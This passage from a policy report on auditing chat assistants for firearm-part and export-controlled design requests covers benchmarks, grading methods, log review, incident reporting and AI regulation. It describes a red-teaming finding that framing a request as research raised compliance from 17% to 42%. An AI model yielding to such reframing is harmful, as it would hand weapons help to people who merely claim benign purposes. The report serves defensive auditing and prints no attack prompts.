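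*Guardrails Under Test*, an article about the benchmark, explains that the testers worded each request in three ways, with a harmful purpose, with no stated purpose and as a self-described researcher. Changing the purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. The benchmark counts every compliant answer as a failure, although a company might reasonably tell a researcher some things it would not tell a self-declared attacker. An audit of a gun-parts policy could use the same three versions if the policy stated the right answer to each.

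The testers also had software run equivalent web searches to gather what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded how much the model's answer added. This is a practical way to estimate uplift. By that measure, about a third of the responses gave usable help beyond ordinary search results. The figures for individual models are less reliable. If the testers spread the questions evenly, each model gave only about 92 answers across 26 kinds of misuse, or one for each combination of misuse and stated purpose.

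General safety benchmarks barely cover guns. HarmBench, a widely used set of 510 harmful requests from 2024, has a category for chemical and biological weapons but none for firearms. MLCommons, an industry consortium, lists the production of unregistered firearms as an example under its broad category of non-violent crime. Over-refusal tests are no more specific. XSTest has 250 safe questions, many of which use an alarming word in a harmless sense, as in killing a computer process. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, including violence and illegal activity, but no category for weapons.

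No public benchmark appears to test whether a chat assistant supplies build files for regulated gun parts. Liu and colleagues tested printable shapes, but on image-to-3D models rather than chat assistants. The Law Reform Institute tested export-controlled designs but reported no failure rates. A good score on a general benchmark is therefore almost no evidence of how a company's assistant handles requests for gun or aerospace parts.

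### Judging a file without making the part

An auditor can decide whether the assistant broke its rule without printing a gun part. If the rule forbids any build file for a frame, a firearms examiner can open the file on an isolated computer and compare it with a checklist written in advance. A geometry kernel can check whether the shape is a valid solid and list its features. The examiner records a grade, and the auditor deletes the file or locks it away. This method can't show whether the part would survive use, but the rule usually doesn't depend on that.

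GAO faced the same problem when it checked whether bomb plans were feasible. It used research, surveillance of the suggested places and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, without building anything. Its conclusion that the plans were feasible therefore rests on expert judgement, which is enough to support a warning.

Harmless stand-ins, such as a drawing of an ordinary bracket with an invented export marking, are as useful for audits as for training. Graders of any nationality can read the results, because nothing in the drawing is controlled.

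Some tests will still need real subject matter, and the legal limits on who may label training data then apply to graders too. The safest course is to treat any answer that might be technical data as controlled until a specialist classifies it, and to keep it on a secure American system that only US persons can open. The grader's location also matters for gun files, because just possessing one in New South Wales could be a crime. California's new protection for sharing gun files applies to work on blocking technology for printers and may not cover tests of a chat assistant.

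The company needs to see its failures to fix them, but the same limits apply to its staff. An auditor can give the full record to a few people whose status the company has checked and send everyone else a description of the mistake.

Auditors who test a system without the company's permission may break its terms of use and have their accounts suspended. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith testing, provided the auditors follow established practice.

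### What the public can see

A public report can include the policy and model versions, the dates, the number of tests in each class, the failure rates with their upper bounds, and how often the graders agreed. None of these would help anyone make a part. The report should leave out the successful requests, the assistant's answers and any method that got past a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues suggest a redacted version for outsiders and a full one for the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators. They would also let the company correct factual errors, and have findings expire when changes to the assistant undermine them.

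Auditors disagree about whether to name the systems they test. CCDH named all ten. GAO labelled its four platforms by letter, redacted specific results and shared its findings with the companies when they asked. GAO's caution makes sense for a search that ended in bomb plans, particularly since a ranking based on one run per platform would have been almost meaningless. An audit with several hundred tests per system should name the companies. Otherwise, customers can't use the results to choose a safer assistant, and companies have less reason to improve.

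### Reading the logs

Auditors can test how an assistant answers the questions they think of, but they need logs to see what people actually ask. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to use its model to build missiles. Testing the model with questions about student rocket engines would not have revealed those attempts.

An auditor who reads only flagged conversations can find false alarms but not missed cases. Finding missed cases requires a large sample of unflagged conversations. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 unflagged requests would contain about three harmful ones, even if the detector had caught none. Auditors can search more efficiently by sampling unflagged sessions in which someone uploaded an engineering drawing or exported a CAD file, and by adding cases discovered in other ways.

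Auditors also need logs that link accounts held by the same person. According to Security Management, citing the Associated Press, the Tumbler Ridge shooter got around OpenAI's ban by opening a second account. An auditor who reviewed only the first account would have recorded the ban as a success.

The main drawback of auditing is the loss of privacy. A log may contain an unpatented invention, a confession or a customer's controlled drawing, so reading it can harm the user and may even count as an export. The company can remove names, show reviewers only the relevant part of the conversation, keep a record of who read it and delete copies when the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues suggest having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. But a summary may leave out the detail that made an answer dangerous, so a few authorised people should compare some summaries with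 the originals. Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company keeps no record of their conversations, so only those customers can audit their CAD sessions.

### Reporting incidents

An incident is a failure that reached a real user, such as when the assistant provides a build file for a conversion device or redesigns a part from a marked drawing. A useful internal report records the versions of the model and policy, what the user received, which safeguard failed and whether anyone can limit the damage. Reports to the police need a separate, much higher threshold, because most flags are mistakes. Companies already make many such reports. Meta says it contacted law enforcement more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks, according to the Irish Examiner.

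Export law can require a company to report what an audit finds. The ITAR require anyone who learns of an export of technical data to China or another proscribed country to tell the State Department immediately. The department encourages voluntary disclosure of other violations and may reduce the penalty in return. A company that audits its logs may therefore find that it has to report itself, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to avoid audits. The agencies could ease that concern by saying how they would treat a company that found a leaked design through a careful audit and fixed the cause.

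### What AI laws require

The new AI laws mostly concern much larger harms than a printed gun would cause. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must describe their use of outside evaluators but don't have to hire any. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

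In September 2026, California added laws that create a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The summary of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes standards for audits, which don't by themselves oblige any company to have an audit, although the headline says the laws require them.

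A federal executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release, with a classified benchmark for hacking abilities. *Guardrails Under Test* adds that the government's existing agreements with AI companies cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Gun parts and most aerospace designs are outside all of these areas.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice calls for independent evaluators in many cases, but the only weapons on its list of risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits, but only of very large online platforms and search engines. Kaun recommended in May 2026 that the EU treat large standalone chatbots as search engines under that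 law. The companies that run them would then have to pay for a yearly audit, but the auditors would check compliance with the Digital Services Act and would consider a company's rule on pistol frames only as part of the wider risks the Act covers.
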